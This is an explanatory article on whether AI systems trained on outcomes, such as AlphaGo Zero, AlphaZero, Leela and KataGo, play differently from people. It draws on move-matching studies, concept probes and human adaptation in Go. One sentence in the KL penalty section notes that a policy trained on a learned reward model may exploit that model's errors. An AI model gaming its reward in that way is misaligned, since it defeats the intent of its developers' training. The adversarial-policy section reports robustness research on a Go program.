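# Whether AI systems trained on outcomes develop strategies unlike human ones

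## What would make a strategy unlike a human one?

A machine-learning system can learn a skill by copying people (*imitation learning*) or by trying things out and keeping what works (*reinforcement learning*). Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its score, not for resembling people, so the system might win games or solve problems in ways that people do not use, would not think of or cannot follow. This possibility first arose with programs that play chess and Go. It is more complicated for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from human text before they are rewarded for results.

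### Copying people and rewarding results

Both methods train a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights.

Imitation learning starts from a record of what people did. Training adjusts a network's weights until it gives high probability to the moves in the record. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses another common name for this, behavioural cloning. If players of a certain strength castle in 70% of the games that reach some position, a perfect copy of them also castles there 70% of the time, and it makes the same blunders as often as they do.

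Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a record. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. With an *outcome reward*, the number depends only on the final result, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a win earns the same reward whether or not a person would have won that way. All forty or so moves in a game share that reward, which means a bad move in a won game gets credit along with the good ones. Over many games this evens out, since bad moves turn up more often in losses.

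In *self-play* the system learns by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned this way. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. A network starts with random weights and plays itself, using a tree search to look ahead through possible moves and replies. Training then moves the network towards the choices the search made and teaches it to predict who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better choices to learn from. The loop uses no human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) notes that twelve million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

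### From predicting text to reasoning

Developers train language models with both methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they begin with *pre-training*, feeding a network enormous amounts of text so that it learns to predict how each passage continues. This is imitation learning, and it produces a *base model*. All later training is *post-training*. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, which is more imitation, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. They may also give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests, and reward it for getting them right. This last method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

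Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. The report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on coffee. An outcome reward would score only the final answer, so the text before it would matter only through the answer it led to. The model starts with human ways of reasoning, but the reward does nothing to make it keep using them.

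A developer can also train a model to copy another model's outputs instead of people's, which is called *distillation*. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained smaller models on the reasoning of its large R1 model. A small model trained this way may reproduce patterns that rewards created in the larger model, even if it never received a reward itself.

### Five meanings of "unlike human"

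The phrase can stand for at least five different claims about a strategy:

1. People rarely choose the action.
2. Experts had not thought of it.
3. People cannot follow the reasoning behind it.
4. It rests on concepts that people lack.
5. The search that found it differs from a human search.

Rarity is the easiest to measure. Researchers can take positions from human games and count how often a program picks the move the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this with games from the website Lichess, using about 500,000 positions for each of nine bands of player strength. Stockfish, a conventional engine that at the time relied on rules written by human experts, matched people 33 to 41% of the time. Selected versions of Leela, which learned from self-play, peaked at between 26% for the weakest version and 46% for the strongest. Maia, a network with a similar design that learned from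 human games, reached about 53%.

These figures have to be judged against how predictable people are. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3, the best predictor of human chess moves, gets 57.1% right on another set of Lichess games, so 46% is closer to human play than it sounds. Go has a comparable predictor, the human-imitation network of the program KataGo, which *Matilda* (2026) uses alongside Maia-3. Such a network also gives the probability that a player of a given strength would choose a given move, which is a better measure than counting matches.

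People who look for cheating in online chess face this question in practice. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes suspicious play as a systematic departure from what people in general, or the player in question, would do. It also warns against relying only on agreement with an engine. When there is a piece to recapture, for example, the engine usually chooses the same move as everyone else. How rarely people play a move is also an imperfect measure, because bad moves are rare too. The version of Leela that matched people least was still early in its training, which began from random play.

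Finding out whether experts had already thought of a move requires a historical record. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, count a Go player's decision as novel if the move was previously unobserved. This test is clear, but game records omit moves that players considered and rejected. They also can't cover chess play much beyond move 15, because there are too many possible games, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Transcendence*. A new move late in a game may therefore mean only that the position is new.

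An experiment can test whether people would find a strategy by giving many of them a new problem and seeing who solves it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), participants made ten moves through a network of links, each of which gained or lost them points. The best routes lost points early on but led to links worth 400 points each. In groups made up only of people, one participant out of 600 discovered this. A machine learner found it in under five minutes. Part of the difference was practice, since the machine trained on 1,000 networks in the time that people spent on six, but people also tried loss-making paths less often than they would have by choosing at random.

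The same experiment tested whether people could follow the strategy once they were shown it. In other groups, some participants watched a machine's moves, repeated them and then tried to solve new networks. They passed on what they had learned to another round of participants, and so on for four rounds. In 9 of 15 groups the strategy survived in every round, even after the machines were gone. Between 30 and 50% of the people in each round could put it into words. So a strategy that almost nobody finds may be quite teachable. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but so far has not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. When a system writes out its reasoning, the natural test is whether a competent reader can check the steps and see why they lead to the answer.

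Concepts that humans lack are harder to identify, because researchers must first define what a concept is. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define it as a unit of knowledge and look for it as a direction in the network's internal activity. A direction qualifies as new if it carries information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. It must also be teachable, meaning that another program improves after seeing examples of it. They assume that concepts have this linear form, so their method can miss those that do not. They also note that superhuman play can come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, or from knowledge that people do not have, so an idea that looks new may be a new use of an old one.

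The search behind a strategy can also differ from a human's in how many possibilities it examines and how deeply. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* recounts that chess players generate a few candidate moves, imagine the replies and judge the resulting positions, relying on remembered patterns of pieces. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* calls AlphaZero's selective method "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". It is certainly more human-like than Stockfish's, but no person examines 80,000 positions a second.

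In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people board games they had almost never seen and tested which model of thinking best fitted their judgements. The best-fitting model looked one move ahead and simulated about six games. A standard tree search, which evaluated almost 10,000 times as many positions, fitted people's estimates of who would win distinctly worse. Experts search deeper than these novices, so the gap between a grandmaster's search and a program's will be smaller. A program that searches differently from people can still choose the same move, as when it evaluates millions of positions to reach a move that a club player sees at a glance.

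### Stronger is not the same as stranger

Superhuman strength does not by itself show that a strategy is unlike a human one, because a system can outplay the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues trained networks only to imitate chess players below a certain rating. When the best player in the data had a rating of 1000, the network played at around 1500.

A network that imitates people can outplay them because different people make different mistakes. If it copies a mixture of players exactly, it can do no better than the best of them, since its expected result is the average of theirs. But lowering the *temperature*, a setting that shifts probability from the less likely moves to the favourite, makes the network behave like a majority vote. If each player blunders in a different place, the vote removes most of the blunders. This doesn't always work. A network trained on players rated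 up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect with too little diversity in its data. But the network trained on players rated up to 1000 gained about 500 points by playing the moves that weak players most often choose, which are ordinary human moves.

Leela, which never saw a human game, chose the same moves as people more often as it grew stronger, so training on outcomes does not steadily move a program away from human play either. The deeper-searching versions of Stockfish that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested differed a good deal in strength but hardly at all in how often they matched people. The researchers also found that the strongest Leela chose the same move as the Maia that copied 1900-rated players in 63% of positions, but the same move as the strongest Stockfish in only 47%. If great strength led to a single inhuman style, we would expect Leela and Stockfish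 to agree more often.

How often a program's moves match people's depends partly on the position. When one move is much better than the rest, strong players of any kind tend to find it, so every program agrees with people more often. But if several moves are about equally good, the choice has little effect on the score, and a program may settle on a habit that no person shares and that doesn't improve its play.

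### The pull of the starting point

When developers start from a policy that copies people and then reward it for results, they often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the original. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that language-model training includes this penalty because, when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, that model has errors, and a policy trained on the reward alone may exploit them.

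Write p0(a) for the probability that the human-like reference gives to action a, p(a) for the new policy, r(a) for the reward and b for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL, where KL = the sum over all actions of p(a) × log(p(a)/p0(a)).

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can bring no gain. That requires r(a) − b × log(p(a)/p0(a)) to have the same value for every action the policy uses. Solving for p(a) gives

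p(a) = p0(a) × exp(r(a)/b) / Z,

so p(a) is proportional to p0(a) × exp(r(a)/b). Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as a belief update, with p0 as the prior belief and exp(r/b) as the evidence. The same formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

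Suppose people in some position choose among moves A, B and C, and the reward is the share of games that each move wins.

| Move | People play it | It wins | Policy with b = 0.1 | Policy with b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 57.0% | 2.9% |
| B | 35% | 48% | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| C | 5% | 62% | 15.8% | 96.5% |

For b = 0.1, the weights are 0.60 × exp(5) = 89.0 for A, 0.35 × exp(4.8) = 42.5 for B and 0.05 × exp(6.2) = 24.6 for C. They add up to 156.2, so the policy plays C about 16% of the time. It still plays mostly as people do, although C is clearly the best move. With the same rewards and human starting point but b = 0.02, it plays C about 97% of the time.

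People play A twelve times as often as C. The reward multiplies C's odds against A by exp(0.12/b), which is about 3 when b is 0.1 and about 400 when b is 0.02, so C overtakes A once b falls below roughly 0.048. A weaker penalty means stronger training, in that results count for more relative to habit.

Chess programs offer a rough check. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added tree search to Maia and varied how closely the search had to follow Maia's human-like choices, which is much like varying b. Without search, the Maia for 1900-rated players predicted 53.2% of their moves. This rose to 54.3% when the search had to follow Maia moderately closely and fell to 52.4% when it had to follow Maia only loosely. Most of the settings they tried made the program both stronger and more human-like. People also calculate, so a little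 search makes a program play more like them, but with too much freedom the search makes it play less like them.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing its famous move 37 at 1 in 10,000. If people play C that rarely, and the lost probability goes to B, the policy with b = 0.02 plays C about 5% of the time instead of 97%. Halving b to 0.01 brings it back up to 96%, so enough pressure can turn a very rare move into the standard one.

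Training with a penalty for departing from human play cannot make a policy choose a move that people never play. If p0(C) = 0, then p(C) = 0 for every positive b, however good C is. Removing the penalty is not enough by itself, because a policy that never tries C never receives the reward that would make C more likely. Neural networks usually give every action some tiny probability, so exact zeros tend to come from a design decision. For example, Jacob and colleagues' program for the board game Diplomacy considered at most 30 likely actions per player, drawn from a network that copies people, so it could not choose a plan outside those 30, however strong. A self-play program that begins with random weights has no human reference to limit it.

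In a language model the "action" is a whole text, and the penalty adds up over its tokens (words and word fragments). If the trained model makes each token of a 100-token solution twice as likely as the reference did, and b = 0.02, the penalty is 100 × 0.02 × log 2, or about 1.4. That is more than the entire reward if a correct answer earns 1. Doubling the probability of a single decisive token adds only about 0.014. The penalty therefore allows a few pivotal departures from human-like text but strongly discourages a wholesale change of style. It also makes the base model's rarest successes important, so researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

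## Did Go programs trained without human games play differently from people?

Go allows an unusually direct test because DeepMind built one champion program that first learned from human games, and then a stronger one that never saw any. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to enclose more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Nobody can calculate the best move in most positions, so over many centuries people have developed proverbs, standard openings and a feel for good shapes.

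### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, the earlier program, combined imitation, self-play and search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it with reinforcement learning. DeepMind also trained a value network on games the program played against itself, to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a tree search used the policy network to select moves worth examining. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and by playing quick simulated games to the end.

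The search has to decide again and again which move to examine next. AlphaGo and its successor did this in almost the same way, by adding a bonus to the average result that a move has given so far:

bonus = c × P × √N / (1 + n).

P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has examined any move in that position, n is the number of times it has examined this one, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 30% and another 1 in 10,000. If the two look equally good otherwise, the search first tries the rare move after trying the likelier one about 3,000 times, since 0.3/3,000 is 0.0001. If the rare move then gives good results, the search returns to it because of its good average, and its low starting probability matters less and less. Human habits therefore affect which moves the search examines first, but a long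 search can still choose a move that people would rarely play.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that move 37 of the second game surprised the commentators, almost all of whom thought no human would play it. DeepMind estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. Hassabis (2026) adds in *From games to biology and beyond* that professionals at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

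AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played move 37, which Schut and colleagues treat as a leading example of knowledge that only machines have. An account on Google Arts & Culture nevertheless describes AlphaGo's decisions as "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". Lee won game four after a brilliant move of his own, number 78, and Google gave both moves a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

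The estimate is also less remarkable than it sounds. A Go position can have more than 300 legal moves, and a network trained on human games will give most of them tiny probabilities. If 300 moves each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person would play one of them on 3% of turns, or about three times in a game where each player has a hundred turns. Moves 37 and 78 were remarkable because they were good as well as rare.

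### Learning from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, had no human games to start from. DeepMind gave it the rules, a scoring method and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. Training followed the same basic loop as Leela's, and in detail it went like this:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random.
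2. Before each move of a self-play game, the search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows the most promising moves, bonus included, until it reaches a new position. The network estimates the result there, and the search adds that estimate to the average of every move on the way.
3. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves in proportion to how often the search examined them. After that it plays the one the search examined most.
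4. When the game ends, the program stores each position along with the share of the search that each move received (π) and the winner (z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not).
5. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities p closer to π and its estimate v closer to z. It does so by minimising (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that stops the weights from growing too large.
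6. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of self-play games.

The program also mixes random noise into the starting move probabilities for each search, with the noise making up a quarter of the total. This gives every legal move some chance of being tried, even if the network assigned it a probability near zero.

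The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so that result alone doesn't show that human games had held AlphaGo back. Silver and colleagues credit the new network design with about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the new design and training method but started from human games and had some hand-made inputs. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

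To compare the two kinds of training more directly, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from the KGS Go server. It then tested both networks on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

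The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero, by three to five percentage points, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may therefore have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

The prediction figures are weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero played differently from people. Its first choice matched the professional's move about half the time, although it had never seen a human game, and the larger, stronger version agreed with professionals more often than the smaller one. The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of moves in amateur games that it had not trained on. Its accuracy was lower on professional games, and that drop was larger than the gap between it and AlphaGo Zero. Professional moves may be harder to predict, but by this measure AlphaGo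 Zero was not much further from professionals than a network that copied amateurs. AlphaGo Zero was also better than the human-trained network at predicting who would win the professional games, so its judgement carried over to positions that people had created.

### Corner sequences and ladders

Go players study *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that professionals have worked out over generations. Silver and colleagues looked for five common joseki in the program's self-play, and all five appeared during the three-day run. Because the program trained without human games, this suggests that these sequences are more than human custom.

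AlphaGo Zero abandoned some of the human sequences it found. After 10 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence involved a weak move that it later dropped. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later replaced their version with a new variation. After rediscovering much of human theory, it came to favour several variants that professionals had not known. At least one of these, the new 3-3 variation, modified a sequence that people already played.

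The program's play also developed in a partly familiar way. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours, it was playing for territory and influence and had a grasp of which groups would survive.

People learn about ladders in their first Go lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it only one way to escape at each step. The group dies if it runs into the edge and survives if it reaches a friendly stone.

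People can learn ladders early because every move in the chase is forced, so a player can trace the diagonal and check what lies at the end of it. AlphaGo Zero was not taught this shortcut. Either its search had to follow dozens of moves before the outcome became clear, or its network had to learn from finished games that a single stone in one corner can decide a fight in the opposite one. This is probably why it took so long to learn ladders. It seems to have reached the same knowledge as people by building up estimates from many examples, where a person would apply a rule. The network in KataGo, a later program, receives information about ladders as an input.

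### A blind spot in KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and it learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for its weaknesses by training an opponent, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. KataGo did not learn during this training. The adversary started from random weights and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more. The researchers could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but they could not see its weights. The adversary's search used that output to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary self-play assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does.

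The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the adversary. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

They then trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo with the passing fix and no search. Against the ordinary version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million simulations a move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

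The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

People can use the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way. The adversary was trained only to win, and it found a strategy that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used in years of public play against KataGo.

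KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was forming. This soon stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One had attacker and defender take turns improving for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. Each defence could stop all or most existing attacks, but newly trained attacks succeeded.

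| Defence | Win rate of a new attack | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these attacks except the first used rings. The first got KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recovering. The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games won 4% when the defender ran 4,096 simulations a move. But a different adversary, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, still won 42% against the same defender at 65,536 simulations a move.

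These failures suggest that KataGo's understanding of the board isn't just a better version of a person's. A beginner who knows how capture works can apply the rule to a ring as easily as to any other group. The new rings that broke the defences looked much the same to people and were no harder to defend against, yet the programs had to learn them almost case by case. KataGo's developer proposed that the network had learned a local method for telling whether a group was safe, which failed on large groups. This type of network works by combining information from neighbouring points, which seemed a likely cause of the problem, but the transformer doesn't have this restriction and lost to the same trick.

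Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither will try to trap the other, so neither loses a game because of the mistake. Search does little to correct this because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine. If the network is almost certain that a ring is safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would capture it.

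The lack of human games in training may not have caused this weakness, however. People rarely build large rings either, so a network trained on their games might have the same weakness. The programs in these experiments learned mainly from self-play, so that possibility remains open. The attacks do show that a program can choose the same moves as professionals about half the time and still judge groups of stones by something other than the rule people use, a difference that counting matching moves would not reveal.

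### How human play changed

In 2017 AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, three games to none. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. If he were right, players who studied the new programs should have given up much of what they knew.

Shin and colleagues measured how human play changed, using 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available to everyone. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game, although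 a growing record of past games should have made new sequences harder to find.

Before the programs arrived, novel moves by professionals were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than their other moves. Afterwards, the novel moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

Human players could have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Human play still became more novel when the researchers added 600,000 moves from computer games to the historical record, as if they had been played before AlphaGo. Memorising whole sequences cannot explain all of this, though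 players could still have picked up general ideas from the programs.

The size of the improvement is disputed. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, argues from the same data that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. If gains simply accumulated, 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 points over a player's first 30 moves. But KataGo estimates points as if both sides will go on to play like KataGo, and a human opponent will often fail to punish a small mistake. Using KataGo as the judge is also somewhat circular, since players who learn to play more like it will score better. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) defends the method by arguing that only a judge stronger than people can recognise when they improve.

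*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence that the programs caused the change. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Professionals might have found the same ideas eventually, but those without the programs did not find them in the same few years.

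The change looks smaller when compared with the longer history of the game. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared. Japanese professionals had changed the opening far more in the early 1930s.

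Beheim concludes that people and self-taught programs had converged on similar openings. This is reasonable, because players who study with the programs every day would have dropped their old openings if the programs had shown them to be bad. But much of the analysis covers only the first two moves of each game, too few to reveal a new variation in a corner. Players may have kept their openings while changing many of the details, which is where Shin and colleagues found the novelty.

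Human play may also have already been moving toward the programs' style. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that ran 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's more and more often over the centuries, long before anyone could have learned from it, and the match rate then rose steeply from 2017. Beheim similarly says that AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary in 2016 but would have looked totally alien to players in Japan's feudal era.

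But players can evidently make good use of a move for years without knowing why it works. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily by copying moves that programs suggest, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice over 37% of the time. About 40% of professional moves from 1950 to 2021 matched KataGo's choice, at least in the first 60 moves of a game, so Shin's rate isn't a sign of unusual copying. MIT Technology Review found in February 2026 that even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves, according to excerpts posted on a chess forum by towforce (*Article*, 2026). One top player told the magazine that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

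## Does a self-taught chess program use ideas that people lack?

Go professionals can copy a program's move without knowing the reasons for it. In chess, researchers have looked for the reasons inside the programs' neural networks, mostly those of the self-taught AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela. Chess suits this work because players have named and debated its ideas for centuries, and programmers have turned many of those ideas into formulas that a computer can apply to any position.

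### Matching moves at different levels of skill

A program's moves alone give a rough measure of how humanlike its play is. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia, which imitates human players, matched their moves more often than Leela or Stockfish did. They also split their results by player rating, in 100-point bands from 1100 to 1999, a range that includes the Lichess average of 1525.

Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. The strongest version was also the best predictor at almost every level, even for players much weaker than itself. This suggests that limiting an engine's search doesn't make it err as people do, because the shallow versions should then have matched weak players best. Leela's match rate hardly changed with the players' rating. Only Maia could be tailored to a skill level, with each of its nine networks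 predicting best near the rating band it had learned from.

Stronger players are generally easier to predict. *Otter* (2026) introduces a network that learned from human games and takes account of the clock and earlier moves. It matched 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100, 57.4% by players rated 1900 to 1999, and 56.8% by players rated 2000 or higher. This makes Leela's flat rate more notable, because Leela did not match better players more often even though their moves are easier to predict.

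The measured gap between Leela and people also depends on the model used to predict human moves. On the positions that Monroe and colleagues used to test Maia-3, the original Maia matched 51.6% of moves, 5.5 points fewer than Maia-3, so some of what looked like randomness in human play in 2020 was a weakness of the predictor. The data also come mostly from amateurs playing fast games online. Only a tenth of Lichess players have ratings above 2000, so the figures don't measure how often Leela would choose the same move as a grandmaster.

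### Reading human concepts from the network

AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 blocks of computation. Each block produces thousands of numbers, the *activations*, which the next block takes as its input. A *linear probe* tests whether a human concept can be read from them with a very simple formula:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z's are the activations at one point in the network and the w's and b are numbers fitted to examples. If the concept is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a player is in check, the probe converts the total into a probability.

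In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted such probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others, without changing AlphaZero. The concepts were the parts of Stockfish 8's position-evaluation formula and 116 others that the researchers programmed themselves. They repeated this for every block and for many stages of training.

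The probe has to be simple because the board already contains all the information. A powerful enough probe could work out from the pieces alone whether the queen is under attack, which would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself. McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, so any improvement over both must come from what AlphaZero had learned.

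Probes could detect many human concepts in the network, at least in part, including threats, pins and whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. For many of these concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million. Past that point in training, accuracy rose quickly over the network's first ten blocks and then levelled off.

The researchers also asked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. *Material*, the total value of each side's pieces, mattered after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) started to count after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000. When the researchers predicted the estimate from piece counts alone, each piece's value relative to a pawn settled after about 128,000 steps, close to the values in beginners' books.

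Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He found that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth. The version from step 32,000 had a solid grasp and won all 100 games between them. The next improvement, by step 64,000, was mainly in judging king safety. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but it learned what pieces are worth before subtler things, as people do.

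AlphaZero's match with human concepts was incomplete, and for some concepts it weakened during training. Its activations at first matched Stockfish's threat score more closely, then less closely as the program grew stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the network's later blocks.

Some of these differences may come from how AlphaZero and Stockfish divide the work between search and evaluation, rather than from a new idea about chess. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where it was much too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange is over, so its formula doesn't need to allow for the recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange,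 so its network probably has to look slightly ahead.

### Two histories of the opening

AlphaZero's development of chess openings can be compared with several centuries of human play. White has 20 possible first moves. In most early recorded games, White began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players took up other first moves over time. AlphaZero instead began with all 20 moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

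McGrath and colleagues measured this in bits, where a choice among n equally likely moves has log₂ n bits.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| People (1400–1800; late 20th century) | 0.33 bits, like 1.3 equal choices | 1.87 bits, like 3.7 |
| AlphaZero (untrained; after a million steps) | 4.32 bits, like 20 | 2.86 bits, like 7.3 |

The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven, because the human records come from fairly expert players while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner. AlphaZero's self-play games were also quick, with randomness added to encourage exploration. The researchers therefore warn against reading much into its final preference for opening with the queen's pawn.

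For its first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero gave all 20 replies to the king's pawn opening about equal probability. By step 60,000, it gave 80% of the probability to four of them, the replies that have classically been popular with human players. It had arrived at established theory, as AlphaGo Zero did with its corner sequences.

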